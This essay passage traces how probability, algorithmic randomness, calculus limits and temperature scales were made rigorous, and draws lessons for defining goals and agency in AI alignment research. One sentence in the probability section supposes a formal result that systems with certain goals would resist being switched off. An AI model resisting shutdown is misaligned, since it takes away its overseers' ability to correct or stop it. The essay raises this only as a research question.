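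Kolmogorov concluded that one cannot condition on an isolated event with probability 0 without saying which family of alternatives it belongs to, such as the set of all meridians. Borel had already given a more practical answer: ask how somebody would measure the longitude. Shafer and Vovk argue that Kolmogorov's answer cannot fully replace Borel's, and cite an example by Paul Lévy. Someone draws a number at random between 0 and 1 and tells us only the infinite list of numbers that differ from it by a rational number, including the number itself. By Kolmogorov's definition, the number is still spread evenly over the whole interval, so the probability that it is on the list is 0, although we have just learned that it is. No real measurement could give us this information, which is a good reason to dismiss the question, but that reason comes from outside the axioms.

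### What a neutral calculus can do

People can agree on a calculus without agreeing on its subject, as they do with probability. Frequentists and their opponents accept the same proof of the strong law, and they get the same answer for the factory because its records supply all the numbers. But a strict frequentist won't assign a probability to a hypothesis such as a theory in physics, whereas someone who uses probability to measure belief will. Their dispute about meaning may therefore lead them to analyse the same data differently.

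Somebody deciding whether to buy insurance has to choose an interpretation of probability, because they need a particular number and a reason to act on it, whereas nobody needs to choose between the rival constructions of Quine's ordered pair. Kolmogorov thought the link to experience was essential, and he complained in 1963 that the axioms' success had led many mathematicians to lose interest in how probability applies to the world.

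An equally neutral calculus of agency would relate goals, beliefs and actions by rules that people could accept whether they took a goal to be a physical state inside the system or a pattern that helps an observer predict what the system does. It could expose incomplete questions, as the axioms did with Bertrand's. For example, someone who asks how strongly a chess program wants to win might first have to specify the alternatives. Researchers could also prove conditional results, for instance that any system with certain goals and beliefs will resist being switched off.

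But the calculus would not show whether a particular neural network has those goals, just as Kolmogorov's axioms cannot show whether a die is fair. It might also apply to things that nobody considers agents, as the probability axioms apply to areas of land. People who used probability could accept these limits because they had other sources for their numbers, such as mortality tables, the symmetry of dice and the odds at which people would bet, all much older than the axioms. Alignment researchers have no comparably trusted source for an AI system's goals.

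## Did the definitions of randomness converge?

Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin 20 times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Two possible results are

11111111111111111111 and 01101000110111100010.

Each result has a probability of 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. Yet almost everyone would call the second random and suspect a trick behind the first. Kolmogorov's axioms can't account for the difference, because they contain no rule for calling a single result random.

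*Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, by Griffiths, Daniels, Austerweil and colleagues, explains the intuition as a judgement about causes. People ask how strongly a result suggests a random process, and the first string suggests one less strongly because a two-headed coin would produce it every time. Mathematicians looked instead for a property of the sequence itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* calls these two ideas process randomness and product randomness. Scientists need product randomness because they often have to judge whether data are patternless before they have any theory of what produced them.

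### Sequences that no gambler can beat

Richard von Mises wanted to make random sequences the subject matter of probability theory, as lines and planes are the subject matter of geometry. In 1919 he defined a collective as an infinite sequence of tosses that meets two conditions. The proportion of heads must approach a limit, and it must approach the same limit in any subsequence that a gambler could select. The gambler may use the earlier tosses to decide whether to select a toss, but not the toss itself. The sequence 101010… meets the first condition, with a limit of 1/2, but fails the second, because someone who bets on heads at every odd-numbered toss will always win.

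Von Mises did not say which selection rules to allow. If every mathematical function counts as a rule, there are no collectives with a limit of 1/2, because for any sequence some function selects exactly its heads. Karl Popper and others proposed allowing only rules that look at a fixed number of preceding tosses. But no such rule can select digits with a limiting frequency other than 1/2 from 0 1 10 11 100 101…, the whole numbers written one after another in binary. Anyone can work out the next digit of this sequence, and von Mises refused to call a predictable sequence random.

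Abraham Wald showed in the 1930s that collectives exist for any list of rules, even an infinite one. In 1940 Alonzo Church used the new definition of computability to choose the list. He argued that a roulette player can't use a system that nobody can calculate, so the list should include only computable rules. Almost every sequence of fair tosses is random by this definition.

By then Jean Ville, a French mathematician, had proved that no such list is enough. A simple case of Wald's own construction, with the single rule "select a toss if the one before it was heads", shows why. If 1 stands for heads, the selected tosses run 1, 0, 1, 0, … and the unselected tosses do the same, so the full sequence is 110011001100…. The rule gives a gambler no advantage in the long run, but tails never lead, because both series start with heads and then alternate. Wald's full construction adds further rules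 at long intervals and keeps this feature. In a series of fair tosses, however, the lead changes sides infinitely often with probability 1. A collective can therefore break a law of probability, whatever list of rules one chooses.

Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen recount in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* that Wald and von Mises were unmoved. Both saw probability as an applied subject, and Wald questioned whether every such law mattered as much as the convergence of frequencies. In Carnap's terms, they thought their explicatum was similar enough for its purpose.

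Ville's remedy was to let the gambler vary the stakes as well. Let m(x) be the gambler's capital after a string of tosses x. If the bets are fair, then

m(x) = ½ [m(x0) + m(x1)].

Ville called such a function a martingale, and required that the capital never become negative. He proved that for any property with probability 0, there is a martingale whose capital grows without bound on every sequence with that property. Von Mises admitted that he did not understand the theory. Most mathematicians had turned to Kolmogorov's axioms, which let them ignore a set of probability 0 without asking what made its members unusual.

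### The shortest program

In the 1960s, Kolmogorov returned to the question with a measure for individual strings, which Shannon's entropy does not provide. Ray Solomonoff had published a similar idea slightly earlier as part of a theory of prediction, and Gregory Chaitin, then a student, arrived at it independently. The complexity of a string x on a machine M is the length of the shortest program p that makes M print x:

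C_M(x) = min { |p| : M(p) = x }.

A program for 50,000 ones can be very short. A program for 50,000 coin tosses almost certainly has to contain most of the results.

The complexity depends on the machine, but only to a limited extent. Number all the machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Let U be a universal machine that reads e ones, a zero and then p, and does what Mₑ would do with p. Any program for Mₑ then becomes a program for U that is e + 1 digits longer, so for every x

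C_U(x) ≤ C_Mₑ(x) + e + 1.

The invariance theorem implies that the complexities of a string on any two universal machines differ by at most a constant. This constant is the same for all strings, so it hardly matters for very long ones.

Kolmogorov proposed to call strings of maximal complexity random, and a simple count shows that nearly all strings come close. To compress a string of n digits by more than 10 digits, one needs a program of at most n − 11 digits. The number of these programs is

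1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1.

Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ binary programs are shorter than n − 10 digits, and each prints at most one string. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 of them can be compressed by more than 10 digits.

For long strings, this answers the opening puzzle. A million heads in a row are as probable as any other single result, but they belong to a small class of results with short descriptions, and a fair coin rarely produces any member of that class. It gives no answer for 20 tosses, because someone could choose a universal machine that prints the messy string when given the single digit 1 and needs a hundred digits to print 20 heads. Bienvenu and colleagues conclude that the complexity of a particular string has no meaning by itself. In a 2010 paper, Markus Müller tried to remove this dependence on the choice of machine by giving less weight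 to machines that are hard to emulate, but he found that this does not work for the class of all machines.

Complexity also can't be computed in general. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. One could then use it to write another program that goes through all strings of a million digits and prints the first whose complexity is at least a million. Such a string exists, because there are fewer programs shorter than a million digits than there are strings of a million digits. But the search program might be only a few thousand digits long, so the string's complexity would be at most a few thousand, which is a contradiction. People can prove that a string is compressible by finding a short program for it, but they have no general method for proving that it isn't.

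### One class, three definitions

The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf, who studied with Kolmogorov in Moscow in 1964–65, turned to infinite sequences to get rid of the constants. He first tried calling a sequence random if, for some c, its first n digits have complexity at least n − c for every n, but he found that no sequence meets this condition.

To see why, take the first ten digits of any sequence, put a 1 in front, and read the result as a binary number m, which lies between 1,024 and 2,047. Now use the next m digits as a program. A machine can count them to recover m, and with it the first ten digits, and then print all ten + m digits. The program is ten digits shorter than that string, apart from a constant. The same method works with the first hundred or thousand digits, so the difference eventually exceeds any c.

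Martin-Löf's successful definition, published in 1966, relies on statistical tests. A test is a list of sets of sequences, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, with

P(Tᵢ) ≤ 2⁻ⁱ for every i.

A single program must generate, for each set, the finite beginnings that put a sequence into it. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to all the sets, and it is random if it passes every test. For example, let Tᵢ contain the sequences with heads at tosses 7, 14, 21, …, 7i. The probability of Tᵢ is exactly 2⁻ⁱ, and a sequence with heads at every seventh toss belongs to every Tᵢ, so it fails the test.

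Each test must have a program because otherwise a test could check for any particular sequence, and every sequence would fail the test for itself. There are only countably many programs, so the sequences that fail at least one test have a total probability of 0. They include the sequences Ville used against von Mises.

Researchers then found two other ways to define the same class. For an infinite sequence A, the following statements are equivalent.

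1. A passes every Martin-Löf test.
2. For some constant c, K(first n digits of A) ≥ n − c for every n.
3. No martingale whose capital a program can approximate from below makes unlimited winnings on A.

K is complexity measured using programs none of which is the beginning of another, just as no telephone number is the beginning of another. The machine can then tell from the program itself where it ends, so the program's length no longer provides extra information. Leonid Levin and the German mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr independently proved that the first two statements are equivalent, and Schnorr proved that the third is equivalent to them.

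The sequence with heads at every seventh toss illustrates how improbability, betting winnings and savings in description length measure the same quantity in different units. After 700 tosses, the sequence belongs to a set with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A gambler who started with £1 and staked everything on heads at each seventh toss would have £2¹⁰⁰. Someone describing the 700 tosses could leave out 100 digits, minus a small overhead.

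In 1993 Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis, that these equivalent definitions capture the intuitive notion of randomness. It is analogous to the Church–Turing thesis for computation. *Randomness* (2015) reports that researchers on the foundations of the subject consider the problem solved.

### Definitions that disagree

Schnorr himself was not satisfied with allowing martingales whose capital a program can only approximate from below. The program can keep raising its estimate, but nobody can tell how far it still is from the true value. Schnorr saw no reason to require approximations from below but not from above. If we allow only martingales whose capital a program can compute to any accuracy, the sequences they can't beat are called computably random. Schnorr also thought that unlimited winnings should not count if they grow too slowly for any computation to detect.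 The sequences these martingales can't beat under that stricter rule are now called Schnorr random.

These definitions aren't equivalent. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random, but neither converse holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* gives two reasons to think Schnorr's definition admits too many sequences. Some Schnorr random sequences fail even Church's test, so a gambler with a computable selection rule could exploit them. In another Schnorr random sequence, the odd-numbered tosses can all be computed from the even-numbered ones, and vice versa. Schnorr could answer that a departure from randomness doesn't count if no effective process ever reveals it. The encyclopedia replies, rightly it seems, that having a property is different from there being good evidence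 of it.

Giving the gambler more freedom might have settled the dispute. In Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness, the martingale is computable, as Schnorr wanted, but the gambler may bet on the tosses in any order and use each result to choose which toss to bet on next. For decades nobody knew whether this gambler could beat every sequence that fails a Martin-Löf test. If so, defenders of Martin-Löf could have restated his definition in terms of computable bets.

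Liu and Meng (2026), in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*, proved that the gambler cannot. They divided the sequence into blocks and made each block satisfy parity equations, which fix whether certain digits include an even or an odd number of ones. All the resulting sequences fail the same Martin-Löf test. A gambler who knew the equations could work out the last digit in each equation from the others. But Liu and Meng drew each block from a long list of candidates that were so scattered that a gambler almost never stakes enough on the predictable digits to win without limit.

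There are many more definitions of randomness than Martin-Löf's and Schnorr's. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) also lists 2-randomness, weak 2-randomness, Demuth randomness and Kurtz randomness. In *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020), Franklin and Porter note that changing one technical detail of Martin-Löf's definition often changes which sequences count as random.

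All these definitions agree about almost every sequence, so their differences could be called negligible. But this agreement is a poor defence of any one of them, because Church's definition agrees with the others to the same extent, and Ville's objection to it concerned a set of sequences with probability 0.

### Porter's case against a thesis

Christopher Porter, a mathematician and philosopher, doubts that randomness has a counterpart to the Church–Turing thesis. *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness* (Porter 2012) argues that anyone who proposes one must first describe the intuitive conception precisely enough to exclude the rival definitions. Turing did this for computation when he analysed what a human computer does, but ordinary judgements about coin tosses seem too coarse to decide between computable randomness and Martin-Löf randomness.

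Porter's later argument, in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), draws on calculus. Many theorems hold "almost everywhere", meaning that the exceptions have probability 0. For example, if the total rise and fall of a function is finite, its graph has a definite slope at almost every point. Each point between 0 and 1 corresponds to a sequence of binary digits, and the sequences that are never exceptions for any computable function of this kind are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones. For computable functions that never decrease, they are the computably random ones, and for a third class of functions they are the Schnorr random ones. Porter concludes that different definitions are right for different theorems, and that we should judge a definition by whether it captures what is typical in this sense.

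Franklin (2021), in *A Church-Turing Thesis for Randomness?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She considers three properties we would want random sequences to have, and finds that Martin-Löf random sequences do not necessarily have them to a greater degree than other types of random sequences. She thinks a consensus is unlikely.

Some philosophers start from processes rather than sequences. *Randomness is Unpredictability* (Eagle 2005) defines randomness as the unpredictability of a process, so whether a process is random depends partly on what a predictor can know. Cryptographers also need unpredictability. A string generated by a short program is not random by Kolmogorov's standard, but it may still serve them well if nobody can discover the pattern in a reasonable time.

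### What is convergence evidence for?

As with computability, the agreement between the definitions by tests, bets and compression suggests that the class isn't an artifact of one formulation, but not that it is the class people had in mind. Schnorr's rival class has the same kind of support. Schnorr defined it by bets and also by tests in which the probability of each set must be exactly 2⁻ⁱ, and in 2004 Rodney Downey and Evan Griffiths added a definition by compression. Since both classes have three definitions that agree, we can't use convergence to decide which of them is randomness.

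The two classes differ because all three definitions depend on a standard of computability, and Martin-Löf and Schnorr chose different ones. In Martin-Löf's versions, a program need only approximate the relevant quantity from one side: the probability of a set from below, the gambler's capital from below, and the complexity of a string from above. Schnorr set a stricter requirement in each case. The three approaches agree exactly when they share a standard of computability, so their agreement can't justify the standard.

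The definitions were also less independent than they look. Martin-Löf began from Kolmogorov's ideas, Schnorr began from notes of Martin-Löf's lectures, and Levin was Kolmogorov's student. The first definition by complexity did not work for infinite sequences, and Levin and Schnorr changed the measure of complexity until it matched Martin-Löf's class. Chaitin's case is better evidence of convergence, because he proposed the second statement as a definition of randomness in its own right and learned it was equivalent to Martin-Löf's only when Schnorr refereed his paper.

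Kreisel's objection that several definitions may share an error applies even to definitions discovered separately. A better check is to list what the definitions have in common, change one item in all of them, and see whether they still pick out the same things. Computability passes many of these checks, because a Turing machine with more tapes or more symbols computes the same functions. Randomness fails the check when we change the standard of approximation.

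Researchers could apply the same check to agency. Suppose one definition describes an agent as something that maximises a reward, another as something whose behaviour is easiest to predict from a goal, and a third as something that steers its surroundings towards a few outcomes. It would be encouraging if all three picked out the same systems. But if they all assumed a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings, their agreement would be no evidence that the boundary was in the right place. And if a definition measures the simplicity of goals by program length, as some formal models of ideal agents do for hypotheses, the measure depends on the choice of universal machine, up to Kolmogorov's constant. Two researchers using different machines could then disagree about whether a system has a simple goal without either being mistaken.

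## Was epsilon-delta the only way to make limits rigorous?

Calculus had no exact foundation for its first 150 years or so, but it now has two. Students usually learn the one that Karl Weierstrass completed in the nineteenth century, which uses only ordinary numbers. The other, which the logician Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s, brings back the infinitely small quantities that Weierstrass had removed. The two foundations differ in which numbers they include but give every ordinary function the same derivative, whereas the rival definitions of randomness differ on which sequences are random.

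### Calculating with the infinitely small

Suppose a ball rolls x² metres down a slope in the first x seconds. Its average speed between 3 and 4 seconds is 7 metres per second. Its speed at exactly 3 seconds is harder to define, because the ball covers zero distance in zero time, and 0/0 is undefined.

Isaac Newton, who worked out his calculus in 1665–66, let x increase by an infinitely small amount o. The distance then increases by

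(x + o)² − x² = 2xo + o².

Dividing by o gives 2x + o. Newton neglected the remaining o, which leaves 2x, the derivative of x². At 3 seconds, this is 6 metres per second. Gottfried Leibniz published his version in 1684 and wrote dx for the infinitely small increase. Guillaume de L'Hôpital's textbook of 1696 turned neglecting the remainder into a postulate that two quantities differing by an infinitely small amount can be used interchangeably.

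The philosopher George Berkeley attacked this reasoning in *The Analyst* (1734), where he called the vanishing increments "the Ghosts of departed Quantities". He was defending religion against mathematicians who mocked its mysteries, and wanted to show that they accepted worse ones themselves. He objected that o changes its meaning halfway through the calculation, because it must be nonzero when we divide by it and zero when we drop it. He argued that anyone who assumes o is zero must give up whatever they derived by assuming it wasn't, including the expression 2x + o.

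He accepted the answer but thought that mathematicians reached it by making two errors that cancel. Suppose that the area under a sloping line, up to the point x, is x², and we want the line's height y at that point. If x grows by o, the area grows by 2xo + o². The added strip consists of a rectangle with area yo and a small triangle with area o². So 2xo + o² = yo + o², and y is exactly 2x, whatever the size of o. This argument is correct, but we need to know how steep the line is to work out the triangle's area, so it explains why the answer is right without giving us a way to find it.

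### Why the errors were rare

Most mathematicians carried on regardless. Grabiner (1983), in *Who Gave You the Epsilon?*, lists what they achieved in the eighteenth century, including equations of motion for the solar system and a solution for the vibrating string. She illustrates their style with Leonhard Euler's discovery that

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6.

Euler started from the infinite series for sin x, divided it by x and wrote u for x²:

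1 − u/6 + u²/120 − … = 0.

The solutions are u = π², 4π², 9π² and so on, because sin x is zero at every multiple of π. For a polynomial that starts with 1, the reciprocals of the solutions add up to the coefficient of u with its sign changed. Euler applied this rule to his infinite series, which gave

1/π² + 1/(4π²) + 1/(9π²) + … = 1/6,

and multiplied by π². Nobody had shown that a rule for polynomials also holds for infinite series. But Euler could check the result. *Where did the examples of Abel's continuity theorem go?* (2020) recounts that he also calculated the sum numerically as 1.644934, which matches π²/6 to six decimal places.

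Grabiner says such mathematicians were usually right because the functions they met in physics, and power series, seldom cause trouble, and because people like Euler had a good sense of which methods to trust. Attitudes changed towards 1800, partly because some leading mathematicians felt that the old methods were nearly exhausted. Many mathematicians also taught for a living by then, often at military and engineering schools, and had to explain the basic concepts to students.

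By then mathematicians also had a suitable technique. Jean d'Alembert and others had worked out how large the error could be if one stopped an infinite series after n terms. Augustin-Louis Cauchy reversed the question and asked how many terms one needs to keep the error below a given size.

### Epsilon and delta

Bernard Bolzano, a Bohemian priest, gave an essentially modern definition of a continuous function in 1817, but few people read it. Cauchy's textbook of 1821, the start of the overhaul that Soares cites as a precedent, was far more influential. Cauchy defined a limit in words, as a fixed value that a variable approaches until the difference between them is as small as we wish. Grabiner credits him with the first epsilon-delta proofs, because he translated such phrases into inequalities when he needed them. Katz (2021) points out in *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* that Cauchy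 nevertheless used infinitesimals to define continuity, requiring that an infinitely small change in x always produce an infinitely small change in f(x).

Weierstrass removed both the infinitely small and the image of a quantity in motion. In modern form, f(x) has the limit L as x approaches a if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |f(x) − L| < ε whenever 0 < |x − a| < δ.

Here ε is the error that someone is willing to tolerate, and δ is how close x must be to a to guarantee it. To find the derivative of x², we take an ordinary number h, not zero, and calculate

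[(x + h)² − x²] / h = 2x + h.

This differs from 2x by |h|, so for any ε we can choose δ = ε. For example, measuring over less than 0.01 seconds gives the ball's speed at 3 seconds to within 0.01. The derivative is the limit, 2x. Berkeley's objection no longer applies, because h is never zero and we never discard it.

The definition also needs a number line without gaps. Cauchy relied on a geometric picture for this, but Weierstrass, Richard Dedekind and Georg Cantor constructed the real numbers from fractions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Continuity and Infinitesimals* describes resistance to this approach, including from the philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that people get the idea of continuity from perception and that a continuum made of numbers misrepresents it. In Carnap's terms, Weierstrass gave up some similarity for exactness.

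### A theorem with exceptions

The gain in exactness is clearest in a theorem from Cauchy's own textbook. A sum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous, and Cauchy stated that the same is true of a convergent infinite series of them. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed out that the theorem "suffers exceptions" and gave a series of sine waves as an example. In *Untersuchungen über die Reihe*, he also complained that people treated infinite series exactly as if they were finite, as Euler had done.

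Cauchy later discussed a series similar to Abel's:

s(x) = sin x + (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 + …

At x = 0 every term is 0, so the sum is 0. For x between 0 and π, the sum is (π − x)/2, which is close to 1.57 when x is small. The sum therefore jumps at 0, although every term is continuous.

The series converges at each x, but more slowly as x approaches 0. At x = 0.001, the first thousand terms fall short of the sum by about 0.62. At x = 0.000001, the first million terms fall short by the same amount. So no fixed number of terms brings the error below 0.5 for every x.

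Let sₙ(x) be the sum of the first n terms. The series converges pointwise to s if, for every x and every ε > 0, there is an N such that |sₙ(x) − s(x)| < ε for all n > N. It converges uniformly if, for every ε > 0, a single N works for all x. Cauchy's theorem holds for uniform convergence but not for pointwise convergence. To prove the uniform case, we take enough terms to bring sₙ within ε/3 of s everywhere. Since sₙ is a finite sum of continuous functions, it is continuous, so a small enough change in x changes it by less than ε/3. The same change in x then changes s by less than ε/3 + ε/3 + ε/3 = ε.

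Abel found his exception before Weierstrass had begun his work, and nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem* adds that Joseph Fourier already knew of such series. The mistake had therefore been exposed before the new definitions, which showed where the mistake lay. In words, "the series converges for every x" can describe either condition, but anyone who writes it out with ε and N has to decide whether N may depend on x.

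### Infinitesimals return

Weierstrass's success seemed to have put an end to infinitesimals. Cantor, who had made infinitely large numbers respectable, called infinitely small ones the "Cholera-bacilli of mathematics" and considered them as impossible as square circles. In 1960 Robinson realised that modern logic could give infinitesimals a rigorous basis.

We can start with all the first-order statements that are true of the ordinary real numbers and add an infinite list of statements about a new number ω: ω > 1, ω > 2, ω > 3 and so on. Any finite part of the list is true of a large enough ordinary number. By the compactness theorem of logic, if every finite part of a set of first-order statements can be true together, the whole set can. So some number system, the hyperreals, satisfies all these statements. In it, ω is greater than every ordinary whole number, and 1/ω is greater than 0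 but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

The transfer principle states that a first-order statement is true of the real numbers if and only if it is true of the hyperreals. One can therefore calculate with infinitesimals by the usual rules of algebra. Statements about all sets of numbers are not first-order, and may be false of the hyperreals even when they are true of the reals. For example, every bounded set of real numbers has a least upper bound, but the set of infinitesimals is bounded above by 1 and has no least upper bound.

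Every finite hyperreal is infinitely close to exactly one real number, called its standard part and written st. If x is real and h is an infinitesimal other than zero, the derivative of x² is

st([(x + h)² − x²] / h) = st(2x + h) = 2x.

This is almost Newton's calculation, but h is never zero. The last step rounds 2x + h to the nearest real number, 2x, without treating the two as equal, which avoids the contradiction Berkeley objected to.

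Robinson's numbers also allow a new reading of Cauchy's theorem. In 1853 Cauchy restated it with the condition that the remainders "always" become infinitely small, and ruled out the sine series by looking at x = 1/n for infinite n. According to Katz, some historians think Cauchy was groping towards uniform convergence as Weierstrass understood it, while others think he meant the series to converge at infinitely small values of x as well as ordinary ones. At x = 1/n the sine series still has a remainder of about 0.62, so it fails his condition. The two interpretations lead to the same theorem, because a series that converges at every hyperreal point, in this sense, converges uniformly.

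In the 1970s, mathematicians building on ideas of F. W. Lawvere developed another exact theory, smooth infinitesimal analysis. Its infinitesimals have a square of exactly zero, so (x + ε)² = x² + 2xε, with no ε² term to discard. The Dutch physician Bernard Nieuwentijt had proposed such quantities in the 1690s, but Leibniz found it strange that a line could have a length while the square on it had no area. Berkeley's dilemma depends on the assumption that ε either is or is not zero. The theory avoids contradiction by using a weaker logic in which one may not assume this.

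### Did Robinson vindicate Leibniz?

Robinson thought he had realised Leibniz's conception, and there are real similarities. Leibniz held that infinitesimals obey the same laws as ordinary numbers, which resembles the transfer principle, and that one may ignore an infinitely small difference, which resembles taking the standard part. Robinson believed that Berkeley had shown the old reasoning to be inconsistent, but *Leibniz's Infinitesimals* (2012) argues that Leibniz's system contained no logical fallacy and that his infinitesimals were fictions in the way that imaginary numbers are.

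The philosopher Hidé Ishiguro disagreed in 1990. According to *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022), she held that Leibniz never took "infinitesimal" to refer to a mathematical object. He used the word as shorthand for a longer argument, in the style of Archimedes, that an error is smaller than any given amount. If she is right, Leibniz was closer to Weierstrass than to Robinson. *Leibniz vs Ishiguro* (2016), which disputes her reading, quotes the historian Henk Bos's objection from 1974 that any grounds for rehabilitating Leibniz's calculus must lie in Leibniz's own theory. Robinson also relied on logic that nobody had in the seventeenth century. Scholars still disagree, as the title of *Leibniz's contested infinitesimals* (2025) suggests.

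The dispute seems to confuse whether Leibniz's method was sound with what he meant by it. Robinson proved that one can interpret rules very like Leibniz's without contradiction, which Cantor had thought impossible. This vindicates the method, but it is only weak evidence of what Leibniz meant, because Weierstrass's definitions justify the same results.

### What follows for agency

Calculus shows that people can use a concept with great success for well over a century before anyone makes it precise. Berkeley compared mathematicians to sailors who navigate by rules from astronomy that they don't understand. But this success depended on two conditions. Euler could add up his series numerically, so a bad argument was likely to produce a visibly wrong number. Eighteenth-century mathematicians also worked mostly with well-behaved functions, and familiar rules began to fail once their successors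 turned to Fourier's series.

People similarly manage to predict one another with an informal concept of agency. That concept may work less well for advanced AI systems, which could differ from people as much as Fourier's series differ from polynomials. Mistakes about an AI system's goals may also be harder to notice than a wrong sum. These are reasons to want more precision than everyday life requires, but they don't show that such precision is possible.

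The return of infinitesimals is some evidence that a concept dismissed as confused might still be made precise. Cantor was a leading expert on infinity, and he was wrong to think that no exact theory of infinitesimals could exist. A researcher who calls talk of an AI's goals hopelessly confused could be wrong in the same way. But infinitesimals had a long record of giving correct answers, which was a reason to suspect that a consistent theory of them was possible. This case gives less support to a vague concept without such a record.

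Robinson's theory also arrived after Weierstrass had met the need for rigour. It often makes proofs shorter, but Katz notes that one version, SPOT, adds nothing to what standard set theory can prove about ordinary numbers. Mathematicians came to rely on Weierstrass's definition, which did without the disputed concept of infinitesimals. Alignment researchers might likewise find that they can answer their questions about AI systems in other terms, and that an exact definition of "goal" comes later or is unnecessary.

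## How was temperature measured before anyone could define it?

Weierstrass could make limits exact on paper, but physicists who wanted an exact concept of temperature also had to connect it to instruments. They had to build and trust those instruments before they had a definition to check them against. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang traced how they did this in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Researchers who want to measure agency are in a similar position. They can rank some systems by eye, but they have no accepted definition or measure.

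### A thermometer to test the thermometer

To get numbers from an expanding liquid, a thermometer maker marks its level in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divides the distance between the marks into equal steps. If V₀ and V₁₀₀ are the liquid's volumes at the two marks and V is its volume now, the reading is

t = 100 (V − V₀) / (V₁₀₀ − V₀).

A thermometer's reading is the temperature only if its liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. Checking this requires plotting the liquid's volume against the temperature, which takes a thermometer that is already accurate. A second thermometer doesn't help, because the same doubt applies to it.

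A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at 0 and 100 degrees can disagree in between. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that physicists can now use the theory of ideal gases to decide which is more accurate, but they could not have confirmed that theory without a thermometer they trusted.

### From touch to steam

People first judged temperature by touch, which can distinguish a fire from snow but is inconsistent. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

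The earliest instruments, thermoscopes, had a liquid that rose and fell in a tube without a numbered scale, so they could only rank things as hotter or colder. People had reason to trust them because they mostly agreed with touch, and could then use them to overrule touch when it was inconsistent. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water, but a thermoscope in the same water settles at one level. NYU course notes on Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* connect this example with his "principle of respect", which says that a new standard has to respect the old one, though it may correct it in places.

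To compare readings from different instruments, people needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. A table in the NYU notes lists some early choices that look odd now, including the most severe winter cold, the first night frost and the temperature at which oil of aniseed congeals. A thermoscope could show, without any numbers, that the most severe winter cold was not a fixed point, because its liquid would stand at a different level each winter.

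Boiling water was a much better fixed point, but even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where the boiling point was marked. The Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 because of this. Air pressure explained part of the difference, and how gently or violently the water boiled seemed to matter too.

Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan authority on thermometers, suspected that bubbles of dissolved air were making water boil at too low a temperature. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The airless water reached 112.2°C at normal pressure and then boiled explosively, so purifying the water had made its boiling point less reliable as a fixed point for thermometers. Later work showed that dust and other impurities also help ordinary water boil at its usual temperature.

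Experimenters solved the problem by putting the thermometer in the steam above the water, at a standard pressure and in a suitable vessel. Chang concluded that "if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured."

### Which liquid to believe

Fixing the freezing and boiling points of water did not establish how to measure temperatures between them. De Luc tried to test thermometers without relying on another thermometer by mixing water at these two points. An equal mixture should have a true temperature halfway between them, or 40 on De Luc's scale, where water boils at 80. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, according to figures in the NYU notes. Its reading rose by 4.6 degrees over the lowest five degrees of calculated temperature and by 5.3 over the highest five.

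The calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree whatever its temperature. The forum discussion *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, which is about Chang's book, points out that this is generally false of real substances. Measuring how far it is false for water requires a thermometer, so De Luc's method was still circular.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress without trying to prove that any thermometer was correct. He tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he changed something that should not have affected their readings. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of one another even when he filled them with air of different densities.

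A body cannot have two temperatures at once, so if instruments of one type give different readings for the same body, that type is unsuitable as a standard. But agreement doesn't prove the shared reading is right. According to the NYU notes, Regnault did not establish that air expands evenly with temperature, and he tested only up to about 340°C. All air thermometers might have been wrong in the same way. This is the same objection Kreisel raises to convergent definitions.

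### Temperature without a substance

By 1848 physicists could measure temperature about as well as they needed to. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, granted this in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848) but was dissatisfied with the theory, because a scale based on air still depended on the particular properties of air. He looked for a definition that did not mention any substance.

William Thomson used Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, does work, and gives out heat at a lower temperature. Carnot had argued that no engine can do more work than a reversible one, which can also run backwards, using work to move heat from the lower temperature to the higher. If some engine did better, it could drive the reversible engine backwards, return all the heat and still have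 work left over. That would produce work from nothing, which is impossible. All reversible engines running between the same two temperatures must therefore be equally efficient, whether they use steam, air or any other substance.

Thomson first defined a degree as the drop in temperature over which a unit of heat does a fixed amount of work in such an engine. But Carnot had believed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, like water over a mill wheel, and James Joule's experiments convinced Thomson that some of it turns into work. Thomson worked out how Carnot's conclusions had to change, and in 1854 he and Joule proposed a new scale. If a reversible engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out Q₂ at T₂, then by definition

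T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

The work done is Q₁ − Q₂, so the engine's efficiency is

(Q₁ − Q₂) / Q₁ = 1 − T₂ / T₁.

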